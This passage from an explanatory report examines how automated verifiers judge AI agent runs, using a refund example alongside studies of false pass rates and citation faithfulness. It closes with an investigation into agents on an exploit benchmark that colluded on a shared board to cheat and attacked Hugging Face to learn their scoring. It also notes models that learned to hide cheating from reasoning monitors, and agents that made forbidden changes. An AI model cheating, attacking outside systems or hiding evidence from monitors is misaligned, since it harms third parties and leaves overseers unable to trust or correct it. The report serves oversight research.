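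Newer methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which uses the internal activity of a small open model as it processes the transcript. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives results for several frontier models, of which Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this test.

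| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Human-designed team | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | Exact step |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% | Exact step |
| *FALAT* (2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% | Exact step |
| SOAP (2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% | Exact step, on half the transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 69.0% | 32.8% | Exact step or up to three steps too early |

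Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.0% under a lenient rule, since four different answers can count as correct in a run of at most ten steps. SOAP's results are averages over three trials on test sets of only about 63 and 29 transcripts. Even so, the best exact scores are now two to four times those from 2025, though the methods that achieve them still miss the decisive step more than half the time.

Part of the difficulty is that the consequences of an error can be more noticeable than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. A model that looks for the most suspicious step may choose one of the failed recoveries. SOAP corrects for this by giving each step credit for the suspicious steps that depend on it:

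new score of step i = S(i) + γB(i)

S(i) is the step's own error score, and B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much each one draws on step i. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the refund payment at turn 27 scores 3 and the false reassurance at turn 40 scores 4, and turn 40 is the only later turn that draws on the payment. With γ = 0.5, turn 27 rises to 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Turn 40 stays at 4 because nothing comes after it, so SOAP selects turn 27.

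However, SOAP only scores each step, without writing an explanation that a person could check. Its internal signals may also be weak. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that similar signals only partly separated the steps that caused failures from other steps, and trained another model to separate them better.

Who&When also has a more basic limitation for a verifier, which may need to cite turns that aren't errors. In the refund run, the decisive error is the payment at turn 27, but the shop also needs turn 12, which is not an error. A model could score 100% on Who&When and still give the shop only half of the evidence. Every run in the dataset also failed, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would invent an error in a successful run.

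### Training on the location of an error

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, to name the decisive error. To create labels, its developers changed steps in failed runs and looked for the earliest change that led to success. The training set had about 2,500 failed runs, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Part of the reward depends on the distance between the predicted step t̂ and the correct step t*:

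R(step) = exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2σ²)

The number σ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance from the correct turn. If σ is 1 and the correct turn is 27, naming turn 27 earns 1, turn 28 earns 0.61 and turn 30 earns 0.01. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when it rarely finds the exact turn. It makes less sense for citations, because turn 28 may be a routine confirmation that proves nothing about the missing approval. A person who opened turn 28 would probably look at nearby turns too, but a program that checked only the cited turn would find no evidence.

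Results on coding agents suggest that citations need to be trained and tested separately from explanations. In *TrajAudit* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found the faulty step most often, in 55.9% of cases, but gave a correct explanation in only 45.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at finding the step but gave the most correct explanations, at 52.9%. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 used the paper's method and found 54.9% of the relevant evidence (recall), but only 40.5% of the evidence it cited was relevant (precision). It read further into the record than the other models, which helps explain both figures.

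### Four properties of a citation

Most runs in deployment have no list of correct turns to compare citations against. People or software can still judge the citations in each run by checking for the four properties of a good citation.

| Property | In the refund case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the record contains the cited turn | The record has a turn 27 | Software |
| Accuracy: the turn contains what the explanation attributes to it | Turn 27 is a payment of 340 dollars | Software for exact quotations and values; a person or model for paraphrases |
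| Sufficiency: the cited turns are enough to justify the rating | Turns 12 and 27, with a search that found no approval | Usually a person or model |
| Dependence: the verifier's rating depended on the cited turns | Changing the turns changes the rating | Software can alter the record and have the verifier rate it again |

Message identifiers like Petri's make it easy to check that a cited message exists. GopherCite's restriction on quotations guaranteed that quotes appeared in the source, but people still had to decide whether they supported the claim.

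Sauron, the verifier that Scale AI introduced in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, checks existence, accuracy and sufficiency in separate steps. One part of the system investigates the run and submits each claim with a pointer to its source. Software retrieves the source and rejects the claim if it can't find it. If the claim states an exact value, the software also compares it with the source, so a claim that a lookup returned 200 dollars fails if the record shows 250. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that reads only the claim and the cited passage, which should keep the investigator's earlier reasoning from influencing it. A final check accepts the verdict only if the verified claims are enough to support it.

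Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to automate. Software can confirm that 340 is more than 200. If every approval at the shop goes through one tool, software can also confirm that the agent never called that tool before turn 27. But if managers can approve refunds in ordinary messages, someone has to read the messages and decide whether "fine by me" refers to this refund.

Sauron's checks do not establish that the verdict depends on the cited evidence. Its investigator could decide on a verdict because of something irrelevant, such as the customer's angry tone, then find real evidence that supports it, and every claim would pass. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. A correct citation supports the answer, while a faithful one also had a causal effect on it. A model that already knows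 an answer can look for a document that agrees and cite it, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

For a single run, a correct citation may be all the shop needs, because turns 12 and 27 show a problem with the refund whatever led the verifier to its rating. Whether the rating depended on those turns matters more when the shop wants to predict how the verifier will rate the next run. If the customer's anger caused the rating, the verifier could pass the same violation when the customer is polite.

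### Removing the cited turns

To test for dependence, the shop can remove the text of the cited turns, have the verifier rate the altered record and compare the two ratings. Let r(H) be the rating of the full transcript and r(H∖C) the rating without the cited turns C. The effect of the citations is:

d(C) = r(H∖C) − r(H)

The shop should leave a blank entry in place of each removed turn so that the other turns keep their numbers. If the verifier reads a summary, the shop also has to remove the corresponding statements from it, or the verifier will still see the evidence.

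Suppose the verifier gives the refund run a 2 and cites turns 12 and 40. Testing both together could be misleading, because removing turn 12 takes away the policy and may raise the rating on its own. The shop should also test turns one at a time, including some that the verifier did not cite. The ratings here are invented:

| Turn removed | New rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 12, the policy (cited) | 8 | +6 |
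| 40, the closing message (cited) | 2 | 0 |
| 27, the payment (not cited) | 9 | +7 |
| 31, a routine message (not cited) | 2 | 0 |

The verifier relied on the policy and the payment, but cited the closing message instead of the payment. Removing turn 31 is a control. If that had also changed the rating, the verifier might have been reacting to the gap in the record rather than to the missing content. Because a verifier can give the same record different ratings, the shop would need to repeat every row several times. Testing all forty turns five times each would take 200 extra ratings, plus repeats of the original, so the test suits a sample of runs better than every refund.

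An unchanged rating can also be hard to interpret. If the agent repeated the policy at turn 15, removing turn 12 might have no effect, because the verifier could use either copy. Removing both would show that the rating depends on the policy. A small edit is sometimes better than a deletion because it can keep the record coherent. For example, if the shop changes the payment from 340 dollars to 140 everywhere it appears, the rating should rise.

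Edits can test explanations too. If the verifier writes that the run failed because no manager approved the payment, the shop can insert a clear approval at turn 20, and the rating should rise substantially. If the rating stays at 2, the missing approval probably didn't determine it, even though the explanation was true of the original run. The test doesn't show what did determine the rating.

### Whether real citations pass such tests

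There is little direct evidence on verifiers. The closest recent experiment concerns search agents, which find documents and use them to answer questions. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared an ordinary chat model with three agents built from it by training that rewarded correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful, meaning that the model cited a source it had not used. The trained agents did this about as often as the original model, and one did it slightly more often.

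A model answering a factual question may already know the answer without the document it cites, but a verifier can't know in advance what a refund agent did at turn 27, so it may have less opportunity to ignore the record. But a verifier can also form an overall impression from forty turns and then look for turns that fit it. The rate for verifiers could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven. Still, Khan and Bhuyan's result suggests that rewarding a verifier only for correct ratings is unlikely to make its citations faithful.

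Rewarding good explanations might not make them faithful either. Menick and colleagues say they made no attempt in training to ensure that the evidence GopherCite cites is its real reason for an answer. People preferred answers with convincing quotations, and a model can learn to supply those whether or not it used them to reach the answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* also cites research in which models learned to hide evidence of cheating when they were trained against a monitor that read their written reasoning. Those models were agents, not verifiers, but a verifier trained to write explanations that satisfy a judge would have a similar incentive.

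### A reward for the rating and the citations

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from a published system. Let A be 1 if the verifier's pass or fail is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a failed run, let P be the precision of the citations and Q their recall. The formula combines P and Q into one number, F, which is high only if both are high:

F = 2PQ / (P + Q), or 0 if P and Q are both 0

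R = A × (½ + ½F)

Half of the reward is for a correct verdict and the other half is for the citations. A wrong verdict earns nothing.

| Verdict | Cited turns | P | Q | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 12, 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fail | 27 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Fail | 12, 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fail | All forty | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Pass | 12, 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

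Rewarding both recall and precision encourages the verifier to cite every relevant turn and few others, since it could get full recall by citing all forty turns or full precision by citing only turn 27. With GRPO, a judgment that cited turns 12 and 27 would become more likely relative to one that cited 12 and 40, even though both gave the correct verdict.

The formula doesn't score the explanation, so a verifier could cite turns 12 and 27, give a false reason and still receive the full reward. The formula also gives no reward for searching for an approval and reporting that none was found, although the case depends on that search. If the agent repeated the policy at turn 15, citing turn 15 instead of turn 12 would lower the reward unless the staff had listed both as acceptable.

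Successful runs need a separate rule, because they have no faulty turns to cite. The simplest rule gives the full reward for a correct pass, but it doesn't reward the verifier for showing which checks it made. The shop could instead list the turns that a careful reviewer would need to see before passing each run, such as the policy, the payment and the manager's approval. This would give the staff more work on the most common kind of run.

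The reward also does not ensure that the verdict depends on the cited evidence. If most of the failed runs in the training data involve large refunds, the verifier could learn to fail any run with a payment above 200 dollars and cite the policy and the payment. On those runs, it would get both the verdict and the citations right without checking for an approval.

Training on pairs of runs would discourage this shortcut. The shop could copy the refund transcript, insert a manager's approval at turn 20 and reward the verifier only if it fails the original and passes the copy. A verifier that reacted only to the size of the payment would then get no reward. It might still learn to pass any record containing the word "approved", so the shop would need a third version in which the agent falsely tells the customer that a manager has approved the refund.

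## How often verifiers pass failed runs

People rarely recheck runs that a verifier has passed, so a false pass can go unnoticed for a long time. Four recent studies measured the false pass rate (100% minus the detection rate), or something close to it. They compared verifiers' verdicts with more reliable checks, such as people who read the whole transcript or scripts that inspect the final state of a database. The rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of the variation comes from how the designers wrote the criteria, what the verifier could read and what counted as success.

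### Agreement bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as verifiers on about 1,300 runs. The agents' tasks came from two benchmarks, one using simulated websites, such as shops and forums, and the other using ordinary desktop software. Both benchmarks have scripts that check whether a task ended in the right state. The researchers corrected errors in the website scripts, and the corrected scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on another set of runs. The verifiers read the full record of each run, a series of screenshots and actions. They answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as a pass.

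Gemini 2.5 Lite passed 66% of the failed runs, and GPT-4.1 Mini passed 60%. GPT-5 did best but still passed 22%. The same three models rejected only 4%, 4% and 14% of the successful runs, so their errors went mostly in one direction. (The paper's summary gives 50% as the lowest detection rate, but its table goes down to 34%.)

Andrade and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias. It also appeared when the agent and the verifier came from different model families, so it is distinct from a judge favouring its own family. It was worse for weaker verifiers and for runs by stronger agents, whose failures are presumably harder to spot.

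Changing the scoring template did not remove the bias. The team tried more than 28 templates, with different scales and with the possible answers reordered or renamed. On the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53% of failed runs when it had three possible answers and 64% when it could only choose between success and failure. Human-written criteria for the benchmark lowered the rate to 47% but raised false alarms from 10% to 17%.

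Taking the most common of eight answers hardly helped either, with a false pass rate of 52%. Voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common, so it only helps if the verifier is right more often than it is wrong. If the verifier flags a particular failed run 40% of the time, a majority of nine answers would flag that run only 27% of the time. On the failed website runs, only 48% of individual answers were correct on average.

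The verifiers also wrote plausible reasons for their wrong verdicts, so someone who read only the explanations might well have agreed with them. In one case, the user wanted to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent put the first search result in the basket without comparing prices or checking out, and the verifier accepted this as a success. In another case, the verifier accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported.

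### Setting expectations before reading the run

The same models could describe good work on these tasks when the researchers asked about it separately. The team's remedy, self-grounded verification, relies on this. The model M first receives the task q and the opening screenshot s₀, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then receives this description, k, together with the full run H, and gives its rating:

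k = M(q, s₀)

r = M(q, H, k)

The model has to write down its expectations, k, before it sees what the agent did. When the researchers had it write k and rate the run in a single step, the results got worse, because the model tended to fit its expectations to the run.

For the refund, the first step might produce "check the order, look up any limits on refunds, get whatever approval they require, then pay". This list doesn't include the 200-dollar limit, but it would give the model a reason to look for a limit and an approval in the forty turns.

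The table shows the effect on five of the models. The last column is the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

| Verifier | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% | 30 → 41 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 36 → 57 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 49 → 64 points |
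| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 10% → 13% | 54 → 65 points |
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 64 → 72 points |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, with its detection rate rising by 25 points and its overall accuracy by 14. All five models also raised more false alarms, but each model's detection rate rose by more than its false alarm rate, so the method did more than make them stricter.

Some of the extra false alarms may come from how the scripts score runs. If an agent has to buy the cheapest product and buys the first result, the script will pass the run if that result happens to be the cheapest. With self-grounded verification, the verifier rejected runs like this because the agent had never checked that the product was the cheapest. The verifier was right if success requires a method that would work next time, rather than just buying the right product.

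The team also let the verifier send an agent back to work when it rated a task unfinished. On the website tasks, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with self-grounded verification, which used about 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The stricter, self-grounded verifier wrongly rejected correct work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually succeeded anyway, and only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure. False alarms do little harm when an agent can check its work again, but they are a bigger burden when a person has to review each one.

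### A rubric written from the task alone

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase came to a similar view about the order of the steps. They built the Universal Verifier to judge agents that use the web. In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and applied them, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had met. The current version writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, before it sees the run.

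Rubrics written by a model also often included criteria the user had not asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric required ticket prices and links as well, so a good run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

Rubrics could also deduct points several times for one mistake. In another task, the agent had to find the person with the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. Under the improved rubric, it lost points for that choice but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

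The verifier gives each run two ratings. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available, counting only criteria that apply

A criterion such as "report the price of a window seat" applies only if the flight exists. The outcome is a pass if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a fail otherwise.

The process and outcome ratings differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success, such as a sold-out product or a page that requires a login. An agent that clearly reports the obstacle keeps its process points, even though the outcome is a failure. It loses process points for mistakes it could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt. This distinction is useful in training because penalizing an agent for a sold-out product would not teach it to work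 better.

To avoid missing evidence in a long run, the verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the few most relevant to each. It also applies the rubric twice, first using only the agent's actions and text, then adding the screenshots. Differences between the results can expose invented claims. In one run, the agent said a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement, but the paper's abstract gave 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as adding a car part to the basket when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs. One typical run with 47 screenshots required 65 model calls.

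### How much the design improved the verdicts

Experts at Microsoft labeled 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Rosset and colleagues used the labeled runs to compare the Universal Verifier with two verifiers from earlier projects. WebVoyager's verifier reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects relevant screenshots and reads the agent's actions, but not its final answer.

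| Verifier | Model | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 31 points |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 46 points |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 45 points |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 36 points |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 52 points |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 60 points |
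| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 67 points |

The paper attributes the improvement to the design rather than the model, and the table partly supports this. With each of the three models, the Universal Verifier had a wider gap than the older verifiers. But with GPT-4o it still passed 36% of failed runs, so the near-zero rate also depended on GPT-5.2. The older verifiers also became much stricter with GPT-5.2, but they rejected about half of the successful runs.

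The Universal Verifier's strictness also led it to reject about a third of the successful runs. The team used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, in 32 experiments over three weeks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

### When people read the verifier's reasons

A second test used 106 runs that the team had not used in this way. At least two outside annotators judged each run twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading the verdict and the reasons for it. The paper's main results use the second set of judgments. The Universal Verifier passed 8% of the runs judged as failures in that set and rejected 31% of those judged as successes, averaged over three attempts.

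The labels changed a good deal between the two stages. The published rates for one set of verdicts imply these counts:

| | Before people read the verifier's reasons | After |
|---|---|---|
| People and the verifier both passed the run | 11 | 11 |
| Only people passed it | 18 | 6 |
| Only the verifier passed it | 4 | 4 |
| Both failed it | 73 | 85 |

Before reading the verifier's reasons, people passed 29 runs, and the verifier rejected 62% of them. After reading the reasons, people passed 17 runs, and the verifier rejected 35% of those. The verifier's verdicts didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from people changing their minds.

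This affects the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. The claim rests on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The verifier's kappa was 0.58 with the labels annotators gave after seeing its reasons, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier's kappa was only 0.39 with the labels they gave before seeing its reasons, compared with 0.57 between the annotators.

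The later labels may still be better. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, but the verifier's explanation cited a cheaper car visible in the results. The annotator wrote that this and similar cases had shown a habit of rewarding work that looked methodical. But a well-written explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct judgment. The study had no group of annotators who read mistaken explanations, which would have helped measure that effect.

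The verifier passed 15 runs, 4 of which were failures by either set of labels. It passed only 4% to 5% of the failed runs, but so many runs had failed that these made up more than a quarter of its passes.

### Noticing a fault without failing the run

A verifier can also find a fault without changing the final verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take food and drink orders. They tested it in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent was in commercial use, but a test program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. A model judge gave each conversation a pass or fail, with a written reason, on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its service. The judge could also note a suspected bug.

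People then read the full conversations and tool calls. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the system had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

The faults the judge caught tended to be visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, while finding the ones it missed usually required comparing messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A careful agent would have checked the cart for dairy first. In another, the customer asked for the total, then asked two questions about caffeine and said "just confirm my order". To find a mistake, the judge had to connect those words with an offer made three messages earlier.

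The judge's notes suggest that it could follow the conversations. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. It had no criterion for either, so it marked 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice. A separate check, which Zhang and colleagues call the gate, decided whether a conversation passed, and it did not use the judge's ratings. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

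The one-in-five figure therefore reflects the whole system more than the judge. In a shop with the same setup, for example, the judge could write "paid 340 dollars without approval" under brand voice, and the refund run would still pass.

The researchers suggest adding the missing criteria and connecting them to the gate, but they didn't test this, and the gate might then stop conversations that have no defects. The judge wrote a note on 57% of conversations, so a gate that acted on every note could stop more than half of them. Nobody measured how many of the notes were correct. When two people independently labeled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). People miss defects too, but the gap between their rates and the judge's suggests that many of its notes may be false alarms.

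### Polite conversations with forbidden actions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) is the study closest to the refund example. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks in 2,160 runs. The tasks come from tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and written company policies. The benchmark scores each run by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer. GPT-4.1 Mini also judged each run from the transcript and a description of the customer's situation, without seeing the correct answer or the policy.

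When the judge rated a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed.

Im and a colleague labeled 120 runs without seeing any automatic verdict, to check both the benchmark and the judge. They assessed whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. The original judge passed all 11 runs in which they found that the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against policy.

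Im also tested a simple rule, called the boundary evaluator, which fails a run if the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, or didn't change it when it should have. The rule needs no model, but someone has to specify in advance whether each task should change the database.

The next table uses the labels for whether the agent handled the task correctly. Im gives the errors as shares of all runs, so the percentages here are those shares divided by the share of runs that people marked as failed (43.2%) or passed (56.8%). All the judges in the table read untrimmed transcripts.

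| Method | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 89% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the policy | 89% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 79% | 8% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 |
| Boundary evaluator | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| Native scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 |

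The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, did use the policy but became far too strict. It caught every forbidden change but also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct in all three respects.

The boundary evaluator caught every forbidden change, but it was almost certain to, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, and the evaluator's rule uses the same fact. A better test is the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The evaluator caught 24 of these, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 40 for native scoring. In most of the runs it missed, the customer was due a change, but the agent made it with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

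Even so, the rule and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy both had a gap of about 47 points, and the rule cost almost nothing to run. The shop could not use the rule directly for the refund, because the manager's answer determines whether the case should end in a payment. But a similar rule could require a recorded approval before any payment above $200.

Policy compliance was the hardest criterion to judge, for the human annotators as well as the automatic methods. The two annotators agreed on 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after they met to clarify the criterion. Labeling every run "compliant" would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time after weighting, and no automatic method did better. The sample was small, both annotators worked at the same company, and all the judges came from OpenAI, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

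### What trimming removes

In Im's main experiment, the judge read a shortened transcript. The software kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. These cuts could plausibly have caused the false passes, because the middle of a long case may contain the policy, the payment or the missing approval.

Im therefore had GPT-4.1 Mini judge the 120 labeled runs again with nothing removed, including the 57 that had been over the limit. Its agreement with the human labels rose by at most two percentage points, and it passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes instead of all 11. This judge had therefore passed the runs even though most of the evidence had been available to it. Im did not test GPT-5.6 Sol on trimmed transcripts, which might have reduced its accuracy more.

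Trimming did cause errors in another part of the experiment. In some runs, a second model checked each change before the agent could make it. This checker received only the last 20 messages, with up to 800 characters of each. If these still totaled more than 6,000 characters, it received only the last 8 messages. In one retail run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The tool result showed that the order was still pending, but only from character 950 onward, so the checker never received that information. It rejected the change five times, and the system ended the run without making it. In another run, trimming removed the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent eventually gave up.

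I traced only a few runs this closely, so it isn't clear how often this happened. It could have happened more in retail, where 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in airline. Overall, the checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of runs without checks.

The effect of missing evidence depends on what a verifier does by default. The lenient judge passed a run unless something looked clearly wrong, so it rarely needed the text that trimming removed. The checker had to find proof that a change was allowed, so it rejected valid requests when trimming removed that proof. If trimming removed turn 12 from the refund transcript, a lenient verifier would probably still pass the payment. A strict verifier would wrongly reject a refund that a manager had approved if trimming removed the approval.

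### Why the rates differ so much

The kind of task makes a large difference. GPT-4.1 passed 36% of failed runs in the tests by Andrade and colleagues and 77% in Im's. Many website failures are visible on the screen, such as the wrong product in a basket. But a forbidden cancellation looks like good customer service, because the agent is polite and the customer gets what they asked for. The two experiments also used different instructions, so the kind of failure may explain only part of the difference.

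The studies also found different effects from written criteria, perhaps because they used different kinds. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their improvement in agreement with people. In Im's experiment, giving the judge a policy either had little effect or made it too strict. A policy document covers many situations and may not make clear which breaches should fail a run, while a good rubric selects the requirements of one task and states how much each is worth. One of the most effective changes to the Universal Verifier was an instruction to separate minor flaws from serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol might have rejected fewer good runs with a similar instruction, though none of the four studies tested this.

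People can also disagree about what counts as success. The Microsoft team reviewed 30 runs that experts had passed in AgentRewardBench, a set of labeled web-agent runs, and judged 8 of them failures. One task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a mobile phone. A verifier that agreed with the experts on all 30 runs would have had 8 false passes by the team's standard.

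These differences affect published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original verifier gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and Fara-7B a rate of 74.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%, which roughly doubles the gap between the agents. The Universal Verifier also tends to reject good runs, so the true rates probably lie between the two sets of figures.

The Universal Verifier's question about a reasonable user could produce the wrong answer for the refund, because the user is the customer, who got the money. The shop would need to ask instead whether the agent handled the refund as the shop requires, and put the approval limit in the task description so that the rubric could include it.

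The shop would also have to decide how many false alarms its staff can review. If 50 of its 1,000 runs failed and the verifiers made errors at the rates in these studies, the Universal Verifier would flag nearly all 50 failures along with about 304 good runs. GPT-4.1 Mini, as Im used it with full transcripts, would flag only about 24 runs, of which 5 or 6 would be failures, and would pass about 45 failed runs.

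## The Hugging Face investigation: when the record itself is in doubt

Error rates like these are valid only if the transcript accurately records what the agent did. In July 2026, this was not true for some of the agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the reading to a language model, and copies of that model had taken part in the incident.

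OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a shared message board and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

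### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300.

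The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve sweeps over the whole set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. Sol read each transcript in sections and listed the most relevant entries. It explained each entry, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and justified the rating. Another copy of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report on them.

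These outputs resemble those of the full design, with ratings, explanations and pointers to entries. But the investigators prompted the model rather than training it, and it rated single entries instead of whole runs. The summary also came after the ratings, so anyone who read only the report relied on the same model to select material twice.

### What people checked

The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and sections of many transcripts, mostly ones the model had picked out. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that they did their best to check the most important claims by hand. They also tried to get the model to set out its evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. But it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

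Some of its mistakes went unnoticed for a while. It left a large amount of data out of one draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for agents that considered warning people returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real, though there were few enough that people could easily check them all.

A person can check a citation by comparing the claim with the record, but the investigators also had to check whether the record was complete, that is, whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and had Sol search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Sol found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended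 early, the dataset contained only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

The same test had exposed a serious gap on the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, Sol could find the author of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. By either count, most of the activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI later supplied a much larger set.

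The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out who had influenced whom. They estimated the times from entries where an agent saw a clock. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at one entry and 10:10 twenty entries later, they put the entry halfway between at 10:05. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The order of events is therefore probably right in most places, but it is less certain near the start and end of a transcript, where there were fewer clock readings.

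### What they could not examine

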